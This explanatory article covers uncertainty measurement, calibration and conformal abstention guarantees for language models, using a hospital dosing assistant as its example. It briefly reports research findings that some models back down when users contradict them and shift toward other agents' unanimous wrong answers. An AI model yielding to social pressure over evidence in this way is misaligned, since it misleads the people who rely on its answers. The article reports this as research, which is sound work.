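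Before tracing the cause of the 350 mg dose, the auditor should change the figure in the old chart to 300 and run the prompt again. This takes seconds, and if the assistant now answers 300, the chart influenced the dose. Tracing is worth the effort when the suspected cause isn't text that can be edited, such as a pathway that makes the model respond as if it knew the dose because the drug name is familiar. Even then, a positive result is more useful than a negative one. If removing the suspected features leaves the answer unchanged, they may still have produced the original answer, because another component may have taken over once they were removed.

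## How is a model's uncertainty measured?

Even if nobody can trace why the dose assistant recommended 350 mg, the hospital can estimate how likely the answer is to be wrong. Researchers use six main kinds of confidence score for this:

| Score | What it responds to | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | How likely the exact wording was | Probabilities the network has already computed |
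| Agreement | How often the model repeats an answer | Several more answers |
| Semantic entropy | How much the answers differ in meaning | Several more answers and a model that compares them |
| Ensemble disagreement | How far several models differ | Several trained models |
| Stated confidence | What the model writes when asked how sure it is | One extra request |
| Probe | Patterns in the activations | Access to the activations and labelled examples |

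### Counting meanings instead of words

The cheapest score averages the negative logarithms of the token probabilities. For an answer of T tokens with probabilities pₜ:

sequence score = −(1/T) Σₜ ln pₜ

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a score of 0.34, and higher scores mean less confidence. This score can overstate uncertainty because it depends on wording. A model may assign most of its probability to one dose but split it between "5 mg per kilogram", "5 mg/kg" and "five milligrams for each kilogram", so that each version has a low probability.

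Running the same question through the model several times reduces this problem. The answers can differ because tokens are picked at random, and the share of samples that give the most common answer is a simple confidence score. This score suits numerical and multiple-choice answers, but free-text answers also require a way to tell which ones agree.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Farquhar and colleagues developed in 2023 and 2024, groups the answers by meaning. A second model puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. "Give 5 mg/kg" and "Give 5 mg for every kilogram" belong together. "Give 5 mg/kg, up to 400 mg" goes into a different group because the first two don't entail the limit. In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) uses, pₖ is the share of samples in group k, and

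H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose the dose assistant answers a question ten times, and the answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1:

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give ln 10, or 2.30. Dividing the result by this maximum gives 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The formula uses only the sizes of the groups, so the entropy is still 0.80 if the right answer is in the group of two. If the assistant answers "100 mg" all ten times when the nurse asks about the six-year-old, the entropy is zero, which indicates the highest possible confidence, whether or not 100 mg is right.

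According to *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025), semantic entropy targets confabulations, which are answers the model makes up. These tend to vary from one sample to the next. But an error the model has learned, such as a wrong dose from an outdated leaflet, may come out the same every time, so semantic entropy could miss it.

For longer answers, *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) scores one claim at a time. It takes 25 other answers to the same prompt, sorts them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and computes the entropy across the three groups. This version still uses only the model's own outputs and doesn't compare them with a handbook.

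### Ensembles and the two kinds of uncertainty

An ensemble is a set of models trained separately for the same task. Averaging their predictions gives a total uncertainty with two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the models + disagreement between them

Suppose two models answer a yes-or-no question. If both give "yes" a probability of 50%, their average prediction has an entropy of one bit. Each model's own prediction also has an entropy of one bit, so none of the uncertainty comes from disagreement. If one model is certain of "yes" and the other of "no", the average prediction is still 50%, with an entropy of one bit, but each model has zero entropy, so the whole bit comes from disagreement. Researchers traditionally interpret the models' average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty (chance) and the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty (lack of knowledge).

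Ensembles of large language models require a lot of compute. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports that nobody has a practical way to estimate the disagreement term at that scale, and uses a variance-based approximation instead. Some of the studies that *The Origins of Stochasticity* reviews use low-rank adaptation, which trains small add-ons to a model, to produce varied outputs with less compute. However, models that share most of their weights and training text may also make the same mistakes, which disagreement between them won't reveal.

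The split between the two kinds of uncertainty is also problematic because researchers define epistemic uncertainty in conflicting ways. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in a position paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, imagine a system that has ruled out all but two explanations of its data, one under which an event is certain and one under which it is impossible. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between explanations would call it maximal here, while those who define it by the number of explanations left would call it close to zero.

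Aleatoric and epistemic estimates are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite tests by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the two had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999, so they carried nearly the same information. The published example comes from an image classifier rather than a language model.

Conversation makes reducible and irreducible uncertainty even harder to separate. The assistant can ask the nurse for a missing age, but if the nurse doesn't know it, the uncertainty becomes irreducible again until somebody finds the patient's file. Missing information is common. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a well-known set of Google queries were ambiguous. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) therefore separates ambiguous input, gaps in knowledge and randomness in how the program picks tokens.

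Others still find the old terms useful. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* focuses on epistemic uncertainty because its aim is to determine whether a model has enough knowledge to answer. Kirchhof and colleagues themselves accept that the terms quickly convey what an estimate is for and help developers choose which examples a model should learn from next. They ask only that researchers define the terms each time. For a system that has to decide whether to abstain, it is more useful to distinguish between possible remedies, such as asking the nurse, consulting a handbook or answering with a range.

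### Asking the model and reading its activations

A model's stated confidence is the easiest score to obtain, and it is available even from closed models, but it is only more generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people express certainty but not how accurate those statements turn out to be. Stated confidence can also be a poor guide to whether a model will keep its answer when challenged. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to state higher confidence in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, but was extremely prone to back down when the user contradicted it.

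A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations. It multiplies the activation vector h by a learned vector v, adds a learned number b and converts the result into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v · h + b)))

If v · h + b is 1.5, p is 0.82. The meaning of this probability depends on the labels used in training. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trained probes to predict semantic entropy, which avoids the repeated sampling but, like semantic entropy itself, misses errors that the model repeats across samples. A correctness probe is trained on answers marked right or wrong. Both kinds can use activations from before the model writes its first word, so a system could abstain without producing an answer.

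### How researchers judge a score

Let pᵢ be the confidence in answer i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, use three measures of how well the two match:

- The calibration gap, (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ), is the average confidence minus the accuracy. A positive gap means overconfidence.
- Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the sizes of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The result depends on how many bins the researchers choose.
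- The Brier score, (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)², is the average squared error. Lower is better, and a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true belief.

A fourth measure, AUROC, depends only on how the confidence scores rank the answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than random ranking, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

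Suppose three methods each score the same number of answers, ten, and five of the ten are right:

| Method | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% for every answer | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B | 70% for each right answer, 60% for each wrong one | 0.45 | 0.225 | 1 |
| C | 80% for five answers (four right), 20% for the other five (one right) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

Method A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every answer the same confidence score, so a system can't use the scores to decide which questions to answer. Method B is badly calibrated, yet a system that answered only when Method B's confidence exceeded 65% would give every right answer and no wrong ones. Developers can often correct calibration afterwards by adjusting the scores using held-out examples, but this can't separate answers that have the same score.

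### Errors that a model repeats

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested how much confident errors matter when a system uses a score to decide which questions to answer. They ran four models, with three to eight billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA. Each model answered every question once for another language model to mark, then ten more times so that the researchers could compute semantic entropy. They used 70% of the questions to train probes, 15% for calibration and 15% for testing.

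On TriviaQA, many of the Qwen model's answers had zero entropy, and these included both right and wrong ones. A correctness probe gave them different scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier. Phillips and colleagues therefore propose combining the two signals in a simple statistical model. These are the AUROC values on TriviaQA:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
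| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

Phillips and colleagues conclude that the combination generally helps, but their detailed results are more mixed. Adding the correctness probe to full semantic entropy raised AUROC in only 5 of the 12 pairings of model and question set. Adding it to the two scores that take less computation, the sequence score and the probe that predicts semantic entropy, raised AUROC in 19 of 24 cases. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so small differences are weak evidence. Adding the correctness probe looks most useful for a hospital that can't generate ten extra samples per question. On TriviaQA, the two probes together averaged an AUROC of 0.82 without repeated sampling, almost the same as full semantic entropy (0.83).

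A method with a good AUROC can still fail at the strict settings a hospital would want. Phillips and colleagues chose thresholds for target error rates between 5% and 30% and measured how far actual error rates were from these targets. For Ministral on BioASQ, the actual rate differed from the target by an average of 18.7 percentage points with the sequence score alone and 7.0 with the correctness probe added. With semantic entropy, adding the probe only reduced the average difference from 7.1 to 6.1 points. None of the methods was reliable across the four models on MedicalQA, where the models answered only 17–23% of questions correctly.

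### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Phillips and colleagues tested their correctness probe on the same kinds of questions they had trained it on. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, looked at less familiar questions. They trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. They used five question sets, made up of one set of medical exam questions and four-option and ten-option versions of both arithmetic and MMLU-Pro, which covers academic subjects from physics to law.

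The researchers defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave the correct option. They also measured how concentrated its probabilities were on a single option, right or wrong. With M options and entropy H:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. The model's consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is right, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. A confidence score that follows consistency can't distinguish the two cases.

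Yax and colleagues trained each model by adding a probe and small adjustable weights, then rewarding predictions close to the model's true accuracy. They split each set by topic. In the medical set, for example, the models trained on 18 topics, including pharmacology and paediatrics, and were tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin. Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73, although part of the gain may come from using a probe instead of the models' stated confidence.

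Whether the probe's predictions more closely tracked consistency or accuracy depended on the questions. For Qwen3.5-9B on the unfamiliar medical topics, they correlated more closely with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The probe greatly overestimated accuracy on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. In arithmetic, the predictions correlated more closely with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test used easy multiplications, which closely resemble the harder multiplications and easy additions in the training set.

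To check that closeness was the reason, Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on all five sets. The last column shows the correlation with accuracy minus the correlation with consistency, averaged over the ten models:

| Trained on | Tested on | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic subjects or medicine | −0.14 |
| Academic subjects or medicine | All five sets | −0.13 |

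The same pattern appeared across 38,581 individual test questions. The further a question was from its nearest training questions, the more closely the predicted confidence matched consistency rather than accuracy. Predicted confidence also followed consistency early in training. It began to track accuracy later, and only for questions like those the models had trained on.

Yax and colleagues explain this by the information available to a model. A model can use the concentration of its own probabilities on every question but, much like an outside observer, it needs marked answers on a topic to estimate how often it is right about that topic. If the training text contained a false statement, the model may assign it as high a probability as a true one.

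This makes a confidence score less reliable for detecting the edge of a validated domain. If the hospital trained a score on marked answers about adults, the score might catch even the errors that the assistant repeats. But when the nurse asks about a six-year-old, the score would probably depend on how consistent the assistant's answers are. If the assistant always scales down the adult dose, the score would be high even if that dose is wrong for the child. The correctness probe that Phillips and colleagues propose may have the same weakness, because away from its training questions it could measure much the same thing as entropy.

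The trained scores are still useful on new topics. Their correlation with accuracy is 0.81, far better than the models achieved by stating their confidence, and they can help a system avoid questions on which its answers vary. The experiments covered only small, compressed models that answered without writing out any reasoning, so larger models may behave differently.

Some evidence suggests that better self-assessment can carry over between subjects. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used 70,352 comparisons to train models to judge which of two attempts at a mathematics problem had the more trustworthy reasoning. After further mathematics training, their 14-billion-parameter model scored 5.6 points higher than a conventionally trained one on a broad test of abstention. But that test rewards declining questions that have no proper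 answer, so it doesn't show whether the model can detect a wrong answer that it gives every time.

### Calibration of recent models

Recent models can look well or badly calibrated depending on the questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 private four-option questions about physical situations, precise calculations, exact words in books, and facts a model couldn't know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103, and the one human participant scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

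The same two leading models did badly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. An encyclopedia entry on the exam lists their calibration errors in February 2026 as 46% for Claude and 50% for Gemini. This measure squares the differences between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large differences count for more than in ECE. The questions also make overconfidence more likely, because the organisers accepted only those that several earlier models had answered wrongly. A 2025 investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the official answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

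Calibration on *Humanity's Last Exam* has improved since the first models, whose calibration errors exceeded 80%, but more accurate models aren't always better calibrated. On Scale Labs' leaderboard for the exam, the most accurate model gets 54.8% of the questions right with a calibration error of 39%, while the runner-up gets 46.5% right with a calibration error of 20%.

Newer models are still overconfident on some tasks. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), models judged whether texts contained hallucinations. GPT-6 Luna's average confidence was 18 percentage points above its accuracy, and GPT-6 Sol's was 16 points above. Among the judge models, dataset choice accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence and model choice for 15%.

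Good calibration on an easy task doesn't guarantee good calibration on a harder one. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several models a quiz about charts and 41 invented financial questions that required searching through documents. On the charts, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 97.9% confidence and got 97.1% right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was also 97.1% accurate but underconfident, averaging 89.3% confidence. On the document questions, GPT-5.6 Sol got 82.9% right when it received only the relevant files and 78.9% when they were buried among others. Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The document test was small, but it shows why a hospital can't rely on a vendor's published calibration figures. The hospital would have to grade the assistant's answers to its own staff's questions, and do so again before extending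 the assistant to children.

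## What can a guaranteed rule for declining to answer promise?

After grading the assistant's answers, the hospital has to decide how confident the assistant must be before it answers. C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for pattern-recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a wrong answer costs L, abstaining costs c, and an answer has a probability q of being wrong. Answering then has an expected cost of qL, so the system should answer when

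qL < c

and abstain otherwise. If a wrong dose does 20 times as much harm as the delay of asking a pharmacist, the assistant should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 1/20, or 5%.

That limit applies to each answer separately. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives the same ratio, c/L, as the best target for the average error rate across all answers, which is too lenient. If every answer has less than a 5% chance of being wrong, the average is also below 5%. A system that keeps answering until the average reaches 5% must therefore include some answers that are worse than abstaining.

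Chow's rule also needs the true value of q. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, designers can use an estimated probability instead, but an overconfident language model would then answer questions it should decline. Newer methods use the confidence score only to rank answers and choose the threshold with a calibration set.

### Trading answers for accuracy

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, tested such a method on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They scored each answer by semantic entropy, used half of the questions to choose a threshold for each target error rate, and tested it on the other half. These are averages over 100 random splits:

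| Target error rate | Llama 3.1 8B: error rate | Llama 3.1 8B: answer rate | Vicuna 13B: error rate | Vicuna 13B: answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.1% | 39.1% | 5.5% (14 splits) | 4.1% (14 splits) |
| 10% | 9.0% | 60.8% | 7.1% | 13.2% |
| 15% | 14.0% | 77.0% | 13.5% | 46.8% |
| 20% | 19.0% | 87.4% | 18.5% | 64.6% |
| No abstention | 27.1% | 100% | 34.7% | 100% |

To meet the 10% target, the system had to abstain on 39% of questions with Llama and 87% with Vicuna. With a 5% target, it found no usable threshold for Vicuna in 86 of the 100 splits and reported that the target was unattainable. In the other 14, the error rate averaged 5.5%, above the target. This is consistent with the guarantee, which limits how often the method picks a bad threshold across all splits, not just those where it finds one.

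### Conformal prediction with 19 examples

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s, produces a set of candidate answers instead of one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes its most common version, split conformal prediction. Suppose the hospital wants the set to contain the correct dose 90% of the time (α = 0.10) and has a calibration set of n = 19 questions that the model didn't see in training.

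1. For each question, the software computes a score, which is one minus the probability that the model gave the correct dose. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
2. The software sorts the scores and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here this is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new question, the software keeps every dose that would score at most 0.85, which means every dose with a probability of at least 0.15.

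If the model assigns a probability of 0.70 to 350 mg, 0.20 to 400 mg and 0.10 to 500 mg, the set contains 350 mg and 400 mg.

The proof assumes that the 19 calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 20 is equally likely. Random draws from one population meet this condition. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any of the 20 places in the ranking. It has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being among the lowest 18, and whenever it is, the set contains the correct dose. The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the model is, but if the scores were random noise, the sets would be too large to be useful.

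With 99 examples, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, and coverage is again 90%. The larger calibration set is still better, because the 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new questions. The chance of drawing a calibration set whose threshold gives less than 80% coverage is about 8% with 19 examples and about 0.3% with 99. A larger set also allows stricter targets. For 99% coverage, the formula gives position 20 in a list of 19 scores, so the software has to include every possible dose. A hospital needs at least 99 examples before a 99% target can exclude any dose.

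The assistant could answer when the set contains a single dose and abstain when it contains several, but the 90% coverage guarantee doesn't apply to those answers alone. Suppose 100 questions produce 50 single-dose sets, of which 40 are correct, and 50 larger sets that all include the correct dose. Coverage is 90%, but only 80% of the assistant's answers are correct.

### From coverage to other losses

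Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to any bounded loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. For example, the assistant might list drugs that interact with a new prescription, and the loss might be the share of real interactions it misses. A lower threshold for including a drug can only make the list longer, so this loss never rises. If the maximum loss is 1, the software picks the least cautious setting for which

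(sum of the n calibration losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 stands for the new case. Its loss is unknown, so the formula uses the largest possible loss. With 99 examples and α = 0.10, the calibration losses can total at most 9. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on images of the gut, with 1,000 calibration images and a target of missing no more than 10% of the polyp area. On average, the software missed 9.87%. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows how to improve any valid rule of this kind, but the method still requires exchangeable cases and a model that doesn't change.

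The error rate among a system's answers can rise as the system becomes more cautious. Suppose a system answers ten questions and gets one wrong. If a stricter threshold removes five correct answers but keeps the wrong one, the error rate rises from 10% to 20%. For losses that behave this way, the original conformal risk control method can miss its target by a wide margin. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) proves a guarantee for abstention with an added allowance, which depends on how far the threshold moves when one example is removed from the calibration set. If the target is 10% and the largest such move averages 5 places in a ranking of 1,000 answers, the allowance is 2 × 0.9 × 5/1,000, so wrong answers could exceed their budget by 0.9% of all questions. If the system answers only half of the questions, that adds up to 1.8 percentage points to the error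 rate among its answers.

Dong and Shinnou instead calculate an upper limit on the error rate among answers. If k of m calibration answers above a preset threshold are wrong, Hoeffding's inequality shows that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true error rate is no higher than

k/m + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

With δ = 0.1, 20 errors in 500 answers give a Hoeffding limit of 4% + 4.8% = 8.8%, which meets a 10% target. Four errors in 100 answers, the same observed error rate, give 14.7%, which doesn't. Even with no errors, certifying a 10% error rate takes 116 answers with the Hoeffding limit, but only 22 with the Clopper–Pearson limit, which uses exact binomial probabilities. On trivia questions with a 5% target, the Hoeffding version found no threshold in any split for six of Dong and Shinnou's seven models, while the Clopper–Pearson version found one in every split for four of them.

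Trying many thresholds raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. Kotte's procedure starts with the strictest threshold and stops at the first failure, which keeps the total chance of a false certificate at δ. Dong and Shinnou's published algorithm continues past failures without correcting for the number of attempts, so their proof doesn't fully cover the algorithm.

### Removing weak claims from a long answer

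A system can also withhold part of an answer. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, had GPT-4 split its answers into separate claims and score each claim by how many of five alternative answers also contained it. Suppose a calibration answer contains true claims with scores of 5, 4 and 1 and a false claim with a score of 2. A threshold that removes the false claim must be above 2, so it also removes the true claim that scored 1. The software finds this threshold for every calibration answer and then uses the conformal formula to choose one of them, such as the 18th smallest of 19. At least 90% of future answers filtered with the chosen threshold should contain no false claims.

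On short biographies, this raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 25% to about 80%, and the answers kept around half of their claims. A biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, for example, lost his birth date and a claim about award nominations but kept the outline of his career. The share rose by about 15 percentage points both on questions from Google searches, where answers lost about a quarter of their claims, and on mathematics problems, where they lost about a tenth. Mohri and Hashimoto marked only 50 answers by hand for each set, so the results varied between calibration sets by a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. If no claim passes the threshold, the output is empty and the system has in effect abstained.

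The guarantee covers the truth of the remaining claims, not their completeness. The software might keep "Give 350 mg" but delete "unless the patient has kidney disease". In mathematics, it can keep a step but delete the one it depends on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to reasoning by keeping a claim only if all the claims it depends on also remain. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, report that this approach, with hand-designed scores, removed up to 60% of true claims when the target error rate was below 10%. By training a score on marked examples, they kept up to 141% more true claims on competition mathematics problems with the same guarantee.

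### The least a system must abstain

Some targets force a system to abstain often however good its score is. Let µ be the model's average loss when it answers everything, α the target for the answers it gives, and p its answer rate. If the system meets the target, those answers contribute at most αp to the total loss. The cases it declines make up a share 1 − p, and each would have had a loss of at most 1. Therefore

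µ ≤ αp + (1 − p)

and rearranging gives

1 − p ≥ (µ − α) / (1 − α)

Kotte applies this to two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on the task of picking out names in news articles. The 72-billion-parameter version had an average loss of 0.24. With a target loss of 0.10, it must abstain on at least 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%, of cases. The 3-billion-parameter version had an average loss of 0.42 and must abstain on at least 0.32/0.90, or 35.6%.

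The result is easy to check when each answer is either right or wrong. If 24 of 100 answers are wrong and the system declines to give 15 of those, it makes 9 errors in the remaining 85 answers, an error rate of 10.6%. Declining a sixteenth wrong answer lowers the rate to 9.5%.

A real score also leads the system to decline some right answers, so it has to abstain more often than the minimum. In Dong and Shinnou's test with a 10% target, the minimum was 19% for Llama and 27% for Vicuna, but the system abstained on 39% and 87% of questions. Much of Vicuna's extra abstention probably comes from a score that ranks its answers poorly.

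### Why so few systems could be certified

Kotte tested 716 combinations of six open-weight models, eight datasets, six confidence scores and loss targets from 5% to 20%. A certificate required at least 90% confidence that the average loss among the answers met the target. Hoeffding's method certified 51 combinations (7.1%), and a method that also accounts for how much the losses vary certified 72 (10.1%). The most successful method, which certified 80 (11.2%), works like a series of bets that losses will be below the target. It issues a certificate if the bets multiply the initial stake at least tenfold.

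The main obstacle was that most models made too many errors. On seven of the eight datasets, the average loss was between 33% and 80%, far above the targets. On the eighth, a task of extracting fields from documents, it was 3%. Highly variable losses were another obstacle, because estimating their average takes more examples. The betting method certified 72 of the 88 combinations with low variance but only 8 of the other 628.

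The evidence doesn't fully support Kotte's conclusion that the difficulty depends on the ratio of average loss to target, not on the confidence score. The largest Qwen model could in principle have answered 84% of the news cases at a 10% target, yet none of its combinations was certified. Kotte had only two confidence scores for that model, and both had an AUROC of about 0.54 across the models tested on this dataset, hardly better than random ranking. Dong and Shinnou found thresholds for Llama at the same target, even though its error rate without abstention was 27%.

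What the guarantee promises also depends on what counts as an error. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 3B was wrong 55% of the time in Kotte's tests and 16% of the time in Dong and Shinnou's. Kotte accepted only exact matches, while Dong and Shinnou accepted any answer similar enough to the reference answer. Their prompts may have differed too, but the marking probably explains much of the gap. A hospital that reads "at most 10% errors" on a certificate should therefore ask who marked the answers and how.

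The certificates Kotte did issue were reliable. Over five random splits, only 1 of the 409 from the betting method failed on test data. Ordinary thresholds without a guarantee missed the 10% target in 7.5–12.5% of settings and abstained on about 85% of cases. Certified systems abstained on only 7.5%, but that figure leaves out every setting that was too hard to certify, which makes them look better by comparison. The test data also came from the same datasets as the calibration data, and most of the thresholds failed when Kotte applied them to other datasets.

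### Right on average, wrong for a group

Even when cases are exchangeable, the guarantee applies only to the average case. Suppose the hospital uses conformal prediction for 1,000 adults, 50 of whom have severe kidney disease:

| Patients | Number | Set contains the correct dose | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe kidney disease | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| All others | 950 | 875 | 92% |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

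The hospital has met its 90% target even though the method is no better than a coin toss for the kidney patients. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor whose forecasts are right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for everyone under 25.

A 90% guarantee for each individual patient would be better, but earlier researchers proved that this is impossible without further assumptions about the data. For a quantity such as blood pressure, any method with that guarantee would have to give ranges that are infinitely wide on average. The calibration set almost certainly contains nobody with exactly the same age, weight and blood results as a given patient, so the data can't rule out that this patient responds differently from everyone else.

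A hospital could instead ask for 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 5% of patients. Raising overall coverage to 99.5% would achieve this, because even if all the errors (0.5% of cases) fell on one group of that size, its error rate would be 0.5/5, or 10%. But this requires at least 199 calibration examples and much larger sets of candidate doses. Barber and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method can do much better than this crude solution.

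The more practical remedies protect only some groups. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a version of conformal prediction that balances coverage across groups chosen in advance. The hospital could calibrate a separate threshold for kidney patients, but it would need records for about 1,980 adults to find 99 of them. This also doesn't protect groups that weren't chosen in advance. Barber and colleagues propose protecting groups of similar patients instead of every possible group, though this gets harder as the collection of groups becomes more complex. Angelopoulos adapts risk control to overlapping groups, correcting predictions of reoffending across race and sex together.

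Other remedies use a better score or stronger assumptions. The simple score in the dose example tends to cover hard groups too little and easy ones too much. Angelopoulos and Bates describe an alternative that adds up the model's probabilities, from the most likely answer down, until it reaches the correct one. This reduces the imbalance but doesn't guarantee coverage for each group. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) describes a method by Zhang and Candès that comes close to guaranteeing coverage for individual cases if the scores follow a particular kind of distribution.

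Protecting a group's error rate can also leave its members with fewer answers. Suppose the assistant gives single doses and gets them wrong for half the kidney patients and 8% of the others. With a separate 10% error target for each group, it could answer every question about the others, but it would have to abstain on at least 0.40/0.90, or 44%, of the questions about kidney patients.

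## What happens to the guarantee when conditions change?

A conformal threshold stays the same when the patients, the drugs or the model change. In the earlier example, 19 calibration questions about adults led to a rule that keeps every dose with a probability of at least 0.15. Suppose the hospital starts using the assistant on its children's ward. For one child, the model gives 100 mg a probability of 0.90 and the correct dose, 60 mg, a probability of 0.05. The set contains only 100 mg, so the assistant answers with the wrong dose, and the output looks just like a correct answer about an adult.

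Suppose the correct dose clears the threshold for 90% of adults but only 50% of children. If a fifth of the questions are about children, coverage falls to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. The prediction sets may be no larger than before, so the hospital will notice the drop only if it checks answers against the correct doses. The proof is still sound, but it doesn't apply because the children are not exchangeable with the adults in the calibration set.

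### Three things that can change

A conformal score depends on the question, the right answer and the probability that the model gives that answer. A change in any of them can make the old threshold wrong:

| What changes | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of questions | The ward admits more patients over 80 | Questions that the model finds hard become more common |
| The right answers | The manufacturer revises a dose | The model still favours the old dose |
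| How the model scores the same question | The model runs with different settings | The correct dose may get a lower probability |

Statisticians call a change in the mix of questions covariate shift, and in 2019 Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to correct for it. They weight each calibration example by how common such questions are in use divided by how common they were in calibration. If patients over 80 made up 10% of the calibration set but make up 50% of the ward, each of their examples gets a weight of 5, and every other example gets 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. Reweighting can't help with the children, because the calibration set contains none. It also can't correct for a revised dose, which requires newly marked examples.

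### When other agents agree on a wrong answer

Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, studied a change in how models score the same question, which they call a score-mechanism shift. Four open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions about school science and common misconceptions. Hu and Su set the threshold using the answers that the models gave alone. They then repeated the questions along with a made-up conversation in which other AI agents gave their answers. These are averages over three runs:

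| Other agents' answers | Coverage with a 90% target | Coverage with a 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| All the same wrong answer | 73.9% | 86.3% |
| Mixed | 94.2% | 98.9% |
| All correct | 94.1% | 99.8% |

When answering alone, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B both gave the correct answer an average probability of about 0.75. The unanimous wrong answers lowered this by 0.75 for Qwen but only 0.15 for Gemma. Even with a separate threshold for each model, Qwen's coverage fell to 61%, while Gemma's stayed at 90%.

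Average coverage can hide a larger drop for some questions. Hu and Su also averaged the four models' probabilities to make a single predictor, whose coverage fell from 90% to 76%. On the tenth of questions where the correct answer had only just cleared the threshold, coverage fell from 87% to 47%. Some of this drop is expected, since a small change is enough to move such answers below the threshold. But these are the low-confidence questions for which users most need a reliable set. Gemma's coverage on its own low-confidence questions fell to 71% even though its overall coverage was exactly on target.

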